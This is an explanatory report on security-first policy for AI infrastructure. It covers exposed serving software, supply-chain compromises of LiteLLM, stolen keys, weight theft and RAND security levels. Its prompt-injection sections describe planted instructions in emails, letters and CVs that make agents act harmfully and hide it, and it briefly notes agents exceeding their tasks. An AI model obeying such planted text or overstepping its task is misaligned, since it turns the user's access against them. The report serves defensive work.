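# Security-first policy for AI infrastructure: known weaknesses, design and legal duties, and the evidence on preemptive cyber defence

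## What a security-first policy for AI covers

A security-first policy for artificial intelligence (AI) sets security requirements for a system before anyone builds or releases it, and allows those requirements to delay or stop the release. The policy has to deal with attackers who break into AI systems and with criminals and spies who use AI to break into other systems. Both problems involve AI infrastructure, meaning the data, models, serving software, connected tools, hardware, data centres and suppliers that an AI system needs to run.

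### The layers of AI infrastructure

A hospital might give its appointments desk an AI assistant that reads referral letters from family doctors, works out which clinic each patient needs and how soon, books a slot and emails a confirmation. Staff would see a single window on a screen, but there would be six layers behind it, and the hospital would have built almost none of them.

The data layer includes the letters, patient records and clinic rules that the assistant looks up, and the text the developer used to train the model. Anyone who can alter this material can also change the bookings. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for corrupting training or reference data so that a model misbehaves later.

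The next part is the model, which consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The hospital may rent access from a company that keeps the weights on its own machines, or it may run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A hospital that rents must guard its API key, the string of characters that identifies it as the paying customer, while a hospital that runs its own copy must guard a server. Either way, the model receives the letter and the hospital's instructions as text, so a sentence planted in a letter can work as a command, an attack called prompt injection.

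Serving software loads the model, queues requests and passes answers back. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as young, fast-changing and poorly watched, and the faults it lists are mundane: a server without a login, a configuration file that exposes keys to the web, a tampered copy of a gateway library. (A gateway routes requests to several model providers, so malicious code there sits in the path of every request.)

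The assistant is also an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools, because it writes to the calendar and sends email. Tool servers connect such a model to files, databases and cloud accounts, and a single exposed server can give an attacker a way into the whole internal network, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. An attacker may not even need to touch the server. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI agents. It describes a "confused deputy" scenario, summarised by TechInformed, in which an outsider with few permissions manipulates a trusted agent into doing what the outsider could not. At the hospital, a person without access to the calendar could write the assistant a letter that gets it to make a change. The logs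 would record the change under the assistant's identity, so it could pass for ordinary work.

Hardware and data centres supply the computing power. A hospital mostly rents this power from a cloud provider, which makes its account attractive to thieves.

A security-first policy also covers suppliers, because everything else depends on them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that models, plugins, document indexes, prompt templates and the services that filter a model's output can come from separate companies with separate update schedules. A compromise at one of them can therefore reach the hospital as a routine update. The survey recommends signed components and a software bill of materials, which is a list of every part in a product. These let the hospital check where a component came from and find it quickly in an emergency, but they cannot show that a genuine component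 is free of flaws.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides an agent more finely than the list above, into runtime layers inside an outer layer of weights and software packages. It separates them because each layer handles a different kind of data and has its own trust boundary. The parts of the coarser list also need separate defences, since strict permissions on the calendar do not protect against tampered weights.

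### The terms, on the same example

Suppose a flaw in the login check of the hospital's serving software lets an unusually formatted request through without a password. That flaw is a vulnerability, something that lets a person make a system do what its owner did not permit. The main definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so a password shared by five receptionists is a vulnerability too. Flaws can enter as early as design and as late as deployment, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of them.

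An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone knows about or uses before a fix exists. NIST's *zero day attack* entry is a little narrower and covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to work out what the maintainers fixed, then attack systems that have not been updated. Google's analysts found attackers automating this comparison with language models, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. A hospital that holds a patch back for its monthly maintenance window may therefore be in more danger after the release than before. The interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack is called the time to exploit.

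The attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can reach and try to misuse. For the assistant, it includes the login page, the tool server, the suppliers' update channels and the inbox for referral letters. The hospital can take a tool server off the internet, but it has to keep the inbox open because the assistant's job is to read what outsiders send. The hospital therefore has to limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

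*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines a threat model as the assumptions about an adversary's capabilities, goals and access. It divides access into three levels: white-box (the attacker knows the model's internals), grey-box (the attacker knows part of them) and black-box (the attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs). If the hospital uses an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same weights and practise on them, which puts the hospital close to the white-box case even if its own server never leaks. If the threat model leaves out the people who write letters to the hospital, the defender will protect the server but leave the inbox open to attack.

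### AI as a target and AI as an attacker's tool

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the "dual nature" of a threat in which attackers use AI on an industrial scale and also target it. Official schemes divide AI security in different ways. NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for a NIST workshop, distinguishes AI "as the object" of an attack from AI "as the subject" that causes harm.

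The categories do not match. Raunak and Cihon's "subject" group includes both a state's hacking campaign and a chatbot's factual errors, because both are harms that come from AI. Grouping harms by who can act on them is more useful for allocating work. The hospital can repair its own assistant, but it has no control over the model on a criminal's computer. Those who do have some control are chiefly model developers, cloud companies and the police. The hospital would still be exposed if it avoided AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that in some incidents only the attacker may be using it.

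The two problems overlap when an attacker takes over an AI system and uses it. Criminals use stolen access to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant. In one case, a supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs. The keys supplied Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. In several incidents, the victim had not switched on its cloud provider's AI services, so the intruders did. A hospital with a cloud account could therefore receive such a bill even if it has no AI assistant.

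Mandiant investigated these cases, which are presumably among the worse ones, and they give no rate for organisations in general, but they show why attackers want the access. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's analysts count the cost of premium models and computing among the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers can avoid that cost by stealing access. An intruder in one organisation's cloud used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to collect thousands of other parties' credentials in less than six hours, and the traffic went out through the victim's legitimate addresses.

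ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another intrusion, which touched nearly every layer. The attackers got in with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, turned on the victim's AI service, raised its quota of graphics chips and ran their own AI system over the victim's data. Spies have a further motive, which is to avoid monitoring by commercial AI providers. DC News' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes a group that attacked several US hospitals and installed an AI model on the computers it had compromised, where those providers could not monitor its work.

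An owner's carelessness can cause losses for other people as well. Stolen keys also weaken any scheme for keeping capable models away from criminals, because a request made with a stolen key appears to come from a customer the provider has already approved.

### Security and safety

AI security means protecting AI systems from adversaries, and AI safety means ensuring that they behave as their makers and users intend. It is a safety failure if the assistant misreads an urgent referral as routine, and a security failure if it cancels other patients' appointments because someone hid an instruction in a letter.

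Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between safety and security with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has changed anything. The checksum is useless against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The same difference applies to testing. A trial on ten thousand ordinary letters gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant misreads ordinary letters, but very little evidence of how it will handle a letter that an attacker has spent a week composing.

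Each kind of failure can cause the other. In Lin and colleagues' example, a hijacked car crashes. Conversely, an assistant that trusts all its input is easy to hijack. The remedies can also conflict, because training a model on hostile inputs may make it less accurate on harmless ones.

Usage is looser than these definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety, so a policy author cannot tell from the word "safety" alone which duties a document contains. Intent is also an imperfect test, because an AI agent can go beyond its task and enter systems it should not, as an intruder would, with no human attacker behind it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans separate voluntary principles for such cases during training and evaluation, and is considering splitting its main incident guidance into one part on cybersecurity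 and another on misuse and malfunction.

### Security-first, and acting before an attack succeeds

Tallam argues that security must come before other AI goals, and contrasts building it in from the beginning with adding protection afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, asks organisations for a "security-first mindset" when they buy, develop and deploy software, hardware and services. Buying matters most to a hospital, because it will write very little of its own code.

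The alternative is to release first and check compliance later. Suppose an auditor arrives eight months after the assistant goes live and finds that its account can read every patient record. By then the contract is signed, the clinics depend on the service, and narrowing the account's access means rebuilding it. Under a security-first rule, the same finding would have come before launch, when the hospital could still refuse the product. The rule also delays products that would have caused no trouble. Checks before release cannot catch flaws that are still unknown, so patches and audits are still needed afterwards.

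Preemptive defence is a broader idea that covers measures taken before an attack succeeds, rather than detection and recovery afterwards. People other than the system's owner control many of these measures. The four kinds are designing flaws out, finding and fixing them early, denying attackers capable tools, and blocking or disrupting attacks.

Designing flaws out often means applying least privilege, which gives each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. If a booking assistant can see only open slots and one letter at a time, a planted instruction can spoil a booking but cannot export the records. The same principle can apply to keys. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity-management company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials that open only the specific model a person needs, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

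Finding and fixing flaws early involves searching one's own code, coordinated disclosure (telling a software's maintainers about a flaw privately so they can fix it before it is published) and patching quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to patch every day and to consider applying every patch, whatever its severity rating, because attackers can chain minor flaws together. It also recommends using AI to search for flaws, and cites Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos finding flaws that had survived decades of human review. Attackers could run the same search with a similarly capable model.

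To keep capable tools from attackers, developers can reserve their most capable models for people they have vetted. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to IT Brew, it told members in April 2026 to switch to passkeys or physical security keys, which make vetted accounts harder to steal. Developers cannot restrict access to an open-weight model in this way once people have downloaded it.

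Blocking or disrupting attacks means stopping an intrusion or breaking up the services that criminals rely on. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Blocking is hard to separate from ordinary detection. A hard spending limit cuts a theft short, while an alarm about an unusual bill comes after the theft. Mandiant's advice to watch for changes to AI accounts and services falls between the two, because an alert when an intruder switches on a service can arrive before most of the cost builds up.

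### The decisions, in order

Someone writing a policy for the hospital, or for a country's hospitals, has to answer several questions, each of which depends on the earlier answers.

1. Which layers does the policy cover, who runs each one, and what are its known weaknesses? Ordinary software and suppliers come into this as much as models and agents do.
2. Which attackers should the policy assume, and how much harm do they do at present? The answer decides how much cost and delay a requirement can justify.
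3. What must a system demonstrate before release, and who has the authority to stop it?
4. Which of those requirements should be legal duties, and whose? The 272 experts whom Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them.
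5. Which preemptive measures deserve money first, on what evidence, and which of them need a developer, a cloud company or a police force to act because the hospital cannot?

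## Weaknesses in the software, hardware and suppliers behind AI

A hospital can list the ordinary weaknesses of its AI deployment by recording, layer by layer, who runs each component, who can connect to it, and which keys and data it holds. The keys deserve the most care. Microsoft (2026) investigated three intrusions into different kinds of AI software. The attackers went after credentials in all three, and in two they also used the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

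### Serving and orchestration software

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, by default accepts connections only from that computer and requires no login. Administrators can open it to a network so that colleagues can share a model, but if that network is the internet, anyone who finds the address can run, copy or add models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%).

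Rapid7 read the list of models on each server, which shows any models a stranger added. The list would not reveal outsiders who only ran the existing models, so the true share could be higher. However, 3,091 of the servers had labels that look like they were left by automated probes. Such a label shows that a stranger could write to the server, but not that they did any damage.

Counts of open Ollama servers depend heavily on the method. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives 12,269 for February 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, gives 175,000, but that includes every host seen over 293 days, and about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the 175,000 could call tools, so an outsider might get them to run code or contact other systems. Many were on home connections, according to The Hacker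 News (2026). LeakIX reports that Ollama's maintainers do not plan to build in a login, so protection is left to whoever installs it, who can keep the program closed to the network or put a gateway that requires a login in front of it.

The security company Intruder examined a million exposed services and found that many other AI projects also come with the login switched off (The Hacker News, *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, 2026). It also found more than 90 open platforms for managing agents, some of them in government and finance. One, which ran on Flowise, a tool for building chatbots and agents, hid its stored passwords from visitors but let them use the tools those passwords gave access to.

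A login protects software only if the software checks it correctly. Microsoft has high confidence that the three intrusions it describes began with attacks on software that the owners had left reachable from outside. The intruders probably got into Kestra, which runs automated workflows, through a flaw that let outsiders skip the login and create a workflow. Workflows can run commands, so the intruders needed no second flaw. In LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, the intruders read the model providers' keys from the settings of the running program, then used a database password they found there to copy the gateway's own key records.

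The third target was RAGFlow, software that lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents. The intruders altered it to send them every provider key an administrator entered afterwards. An owner who replaced the keys without first rebuilding the software would have sent the intruders the new ones too.

Microsoft recommends treating a gateway like the organisation's most sensitive password store. Owners should patch it, keep its administration pages off the internet, hold the providers' keys in a separate managed store, and give each team its own key with a spending limit. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded credential theft and cryptomining on gateways and tool servers. This shows that attackers are targeting these systems, but not how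 often they get into real organisations.

### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats, notably those built on Python's "pickle" method of saving data, also store instructions for rebuilding the model. The program that loads the file carries out these instructions, so the file's author can run code on that machine with the permissions of the person or service that opened the file.

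The security company Acronis reported in November 2026 that it had found malicious payloads disguised as models, datasets and AI applications on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* gives no count of files or victims for this finding, so the case shows that attackers use this method but not how often.

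The main remedy is to accept only formats that hold plain numbers, such as safetensors, and to open anything else on an isolated machine with no keys. This does not protect against a disguised application, which is code in any case. A safe format also does not guarantee that the numbers are sound, since a model corrupted by data poisoning still loads normally.

### Customers who share a graphics processor

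Cloud companies often run several customers' work on one machine, with each customer in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The containers share the host machine's operating system, although each looks separate from the inside. Software from the chip maker connects them to the graphics processor and has high privileges on the host. A flaw in this software can let one customer break out of a container and reach the host, where other customers' data and models may be in use.

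Wiz's researchers found such an escape in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in July 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* cites the case because the toolkit is so widely used that the flaw affected customers whichever cloud they had chosen. Because the researchers reported the flaw, the result was a round of urgent patching. Cloud companies apply the patch on their own hosts, and customers have to ask whether they have done so. A stronger remedy is to give each customer a separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system, or a whole physical machine. Both cost more, and the Atlantic Council suspects that customers who are short of AI chips will put quick access ahead of security. It also notes that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may have less mature security than established ones.

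Configuration alone can break the separation between containers. In the Kestra intrusion, the owner had given the workflow container access to the container system's control channel. The intruders used this access to read the settings of neighbouring containers, where passwords and keys are often kept.

### Packages, add-ons and hosting companies

On 21 October 2026 attackers published a poisoned version of LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and that the poisoned container images stayed up for about an hour longer. The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing there used LiteLLM, and collected cloud logins, AI keys and saved browser passwords. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison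 LiteLLM* (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, which is not a count of victims because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could access.

This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes the first, on 24 March, as part of a campaign that had already hit Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft to 2,488 corporate domains.

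LiteLLM had strengthened its release process in between. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a private build repository, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Early in the week of the October attack, the team relaxed the rule so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. The attackers, who held stolen credentials for three engineers, then directed the build to a lookalike copy of the source code. The resulting packages carried genuine signatures because the attackers had taken over the signing process. The official source code for that version was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

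A customer could have avoided the October release by pinning each package to an exact version and waiting a few days before upgrading. That delay is in tension with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to patch every day. A hospital can reconcile the two by installing fixes for known flaws at once and delaying ordinary upgrades, provided someone has time to tell them apart.

Add-ons for agents are easier to abuse, because the user has already given the agent its permissions. Acronis counted more than 575 malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A skill is a package of instructions that can include executable code. The malicious ones posed as utilities and installed trojans, cryptocurrency miners and password stealers on Windows and macOS. An organisation can keep a short list of approved add-ons, but someone has to read each one's plain-language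 instructions as well as its code, because the agent acts on both.

The supplier may also be the company that runs the model. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts from three hosting companies. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, dropped the three and stopped listing 125 endpoints (addresses where a model answers requests) as keeping no customer data. Keeping no data limits what a thief can later find in storage, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, which for a hospital could include referral letters.

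### Keys that nobody revoked

The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key, according to the project's own analysis, which The Vanguard USA summarises. On 27 May 2026 someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The platform only needed a token that could propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository.

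The project now says it is revoking every token for every internal system. Cancelling the master key in May would have closed this way in, and a short-lived key would have expired long before October. A token limited to proposing changes would have made the break-in much less serious. A hospital should therefore record each key's owner, what it opens, when it expires, and how to confirm that it no longer works, since a ticket requesting cancellation does not show that the key was cancelled.

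### Cloud faults missing from the public records

A hospital can look up flaws in software it installs, but it has much less information about flaws in the cloud services it rents. Public records depend on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a scheme that gives each known flaw a number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to the numbered flaws, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists only numbered flaws that attackers have used.

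Cloud companies do not consistently publish flaws that they can fix without customers doing anything. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical ones, but they decide which flaws are critical. The Atlantic Council objects that this distorts the public data, and cites Oracle's handling of an incident in May 2025 as an example of how little a company has to tell its customers when no rule requires disclosure.

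The companies' practice spares defenders notices that require no action, when they already struggle with the number they receive. CVE submissions rose by 32% in 2024, and NIST admitted that its backlog was growing. But customers may still need to act after a repair, for example by checking whether anyone read their data while the flaw was open. They also cannot compare providers on flaws they never hear about, and nobody can check systematically whether a flaw in one cloud exists in another.

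Volunteers and companies record cloud flaws in the Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, which Wiz supports, but the database cannot compel providers to report them. A single hospital's own remedy is a contract that requires the provider to notify it of any flaw that exposed its data, even if the provider has already fixed it. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

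### Management controllers, power and cooling

Most servers in a data centre contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. Anyone who controls it also controls the server, and the operating system's protections cannot stop them. In June 2025 CISA added a login bypass in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers had used. Operators should update this software and put the controllers on a separate network that neither customers nor office computers can reach.

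An attacker who stops the power or cooling can shut down servers without reading any data, because servers turn off when they lose power or overheat. Contractors often maintain power and cooling equipment remotely. There is much less public evidence on these systems than on gateways and packages. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, catalogued 38 ways to steal a model but mentions cooling only once, when it asks well-defended developers to secure the whole supply chain, including "the air conditioners". A policy can reasonably require the same separate network and named contractor accounts for this equipment, while stating that the requirement is based on how such systems work and not on a record of attacks on AI data centres.

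### Theft of model weights

Weights are worth stealing because they spare the thief nearly all the cost of making a model. Building an equivalent takes computing power, training data and the right methods, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of its time had leaked. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect weights to become priority targets for states' intelligence services.

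Weights are also easier to protect than most secrets, because the files are very large and few people need to read them in full. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the storage system, copying all of it would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

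RAND's 38 attack routes range from unpatched software and bribery to a military takeover of the building. RAND asked experts how feasible each route would be for five groups of attackers, from amateurs to the strongest states. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each group, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
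|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, least privilege, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
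| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company's report that it meets SL2 therefore doesn't address attacks by dishonest employees. RAND's wording is also weaker at the top of the scale, where it requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand the attacks. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because the necessary hardware did not exist.

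The levels rest on interviews with about 30 experts, and RAND did not test them against actual thefts. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from SL3 being enough to stop everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also warns that the published record understates the strongest attackers, who often go undetected for years. Regulators and companies can use the levels as a common vocabulary, but the levels do not measure the probability that the weights are safe.

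Little is publicly known about how far companies have got with security. Several developers publish policies that promise stronger security for more capable models, but these describe goals. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that no company's actual security level is public and can offer only an estimate. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2.

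Work on the top level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the level into requirements for data centres, is a first revision. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked two hardware measures, both of which RAND had called for in 2024, among the ten most important priorities of 2026. These are confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the processor while it is in use, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring and would gain if other recommendations in the paper were adopted, but their disclosure lists neither hardware measure as a conflict.

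Securing a model's weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. Methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some could be explained in a short conversation, so limiting the data that leaves a building would not prevent their theft.

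The original weights of a public open-weight model are not secret. But if a hospital trains its copy further on its own letters, the altered weights may reproduce passages from those letters and so need protecting. LeakIX found open Ollama servers from which outsiders could copy privately adapted models of this kind.

### Ranking the list

A list like this soon becomes too long to work through. Three judgements about each component help to rank the entries: its exposure (who or what can access it), its reach (what an intruder could get to from there) and the consequence for the organisation if that happened.

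Exposure includes what a component downloads as well as who can connect to it. A server with no open connections can still install harmful code if it fetches the newest version of a package each morning, as many did on 21 October. Reach depends mainly on stored keys and permissions, so a gateway with a public administration page and the keys to every model provider belongs at the top of the list. A test copy of Ollama on a separate network, with no keys or tools, can wait, because a stranger could do little except use up computing power. If an engineer connects the same program to the hospital's calendar, it moves up the list that day.

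Consequence needs separate treatment because organisations often score each judgement and multiply the scores, which pushes rare disasters far down the list. For example, cooling controls score low because few outsiders can reach them, even if losing them would stop every clinic. A sensible rule is to review anything that could halt care or release all the records, whatever its total score.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws can decide the order of items that rank equally. In March 2026 it held 1,551 entries, against 339,010 in the National Vulnerability Database, so it listed fewer than one in 200 known flaws. The absence of entries for a cloud service means little, for the reasons given above. The ranking sets only the order of work. RAND stresses that attackers have several independent routes, so extra spending to defend one does not make up for a gap in another.

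### What inventories usually miss

Inventories tend to list what an organisation bought but omit what its staff set up, such as test servers and experimental platforms. LiteLLM's problems started on an experimental platform. Only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, according to a 2025 World Economic Forum survey that Gekker and colleagues cite.

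Remote-access programs are another common gap. Acronis examined more than 1.8 million computers running its remote-management software and found at least one other remote tool on 63.1% of them. Some of these tools do routine work, while others may be left over from a previous IT supplier. An intruder who takes over a forgotten tool gets the same access as the technician who installed it. The sample includes only Acronis customers, so the share elsewhere may differ.

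Some of the most valuable items are copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route. If a researcher keeps a backup of a model's weights in a folder, an attacker can steal it without getting past the protection around the original. Logs can also contain secrets. LiteLLM found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub access token in its responses, so any gateway that recorded full responses would have stored the token. An inventory that lists the gateway but not its log files would miss those tokens.

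## Weaknesses in models and AI agents

An inventory of servers, keys and log files may not cover the weaknesses of the model itself. A programmer who finds a flaw in a login check can rewrite the faulty lines and remove the flaw from every copy that receives the patch. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so there is usually no faulty line to rewrite. The developer can make a particular mistake rarer through further training, but nobody can test every possible input to confirm that it has gone. An owner therefore needs to know how often an attack works and what the attacker gains when it does.

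### Prompt injection

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. At the hospital, the sequence might start with the instruction to read a letter and book the right clinic, followed by the letter itself. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks the instruction as a command and the letter as information. Developers train models to give their operators' instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that well-chosen words in a letter can overcome.

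In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile text into the model, as when a patient tells a hospital chatbot to ignore its rules. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and needs no account on the system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it. Direct injection mainly matters when the assistant can access more than the person typing can. Indirect injection is usually worse for an organisation, because an honest employee's ordinary request lets the attacker use that employee's access.

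In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and put confidential details into a request that left the company's network, all without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said it knew of no customers harmed by attackers.

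Microsoft could fix EchoLeak because the ordinary software around Copilot's model controls what the model retrieves and where its output can go. But blocking one way for data to leave does not stop the model from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in December 2025 why the underlying problem may never go away. He compared it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can try to detect hostile text, mark which passages are data, or train the model to prefer its instructions, but each method adds a distinction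 between instructions and data that the model's basic operation lacks. Lists of forbidden phrases work especially badly because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

David C concludes that language models may be a poor fit for systems whose owners cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. This argument concerns current models, and a design that truly separated instructions from data would weaken it. Until then, a buyer should distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

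### How often injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models from 2025, across 41 scenarios that included shopping, coding and operating a computer screen. An attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

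Every model failed some of the time. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Some of the organisers work for companies whose models were tested, but the competition hid the models' names from participants.

The participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would often lack this information, and a stranger writing to the hospital would have to guess how its assistant worked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and say that they do not measure how often real attacks happen. The test did not cover attackers who can exchange several messages with an agent.

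A success rate per attempt also understates the risk from a patient attacker, who can easily send more emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

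The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a buyer learns little from a single robustness score. A hospital should ask for test results that cover the kind of work its assistant will do and include repeated attack attempts.

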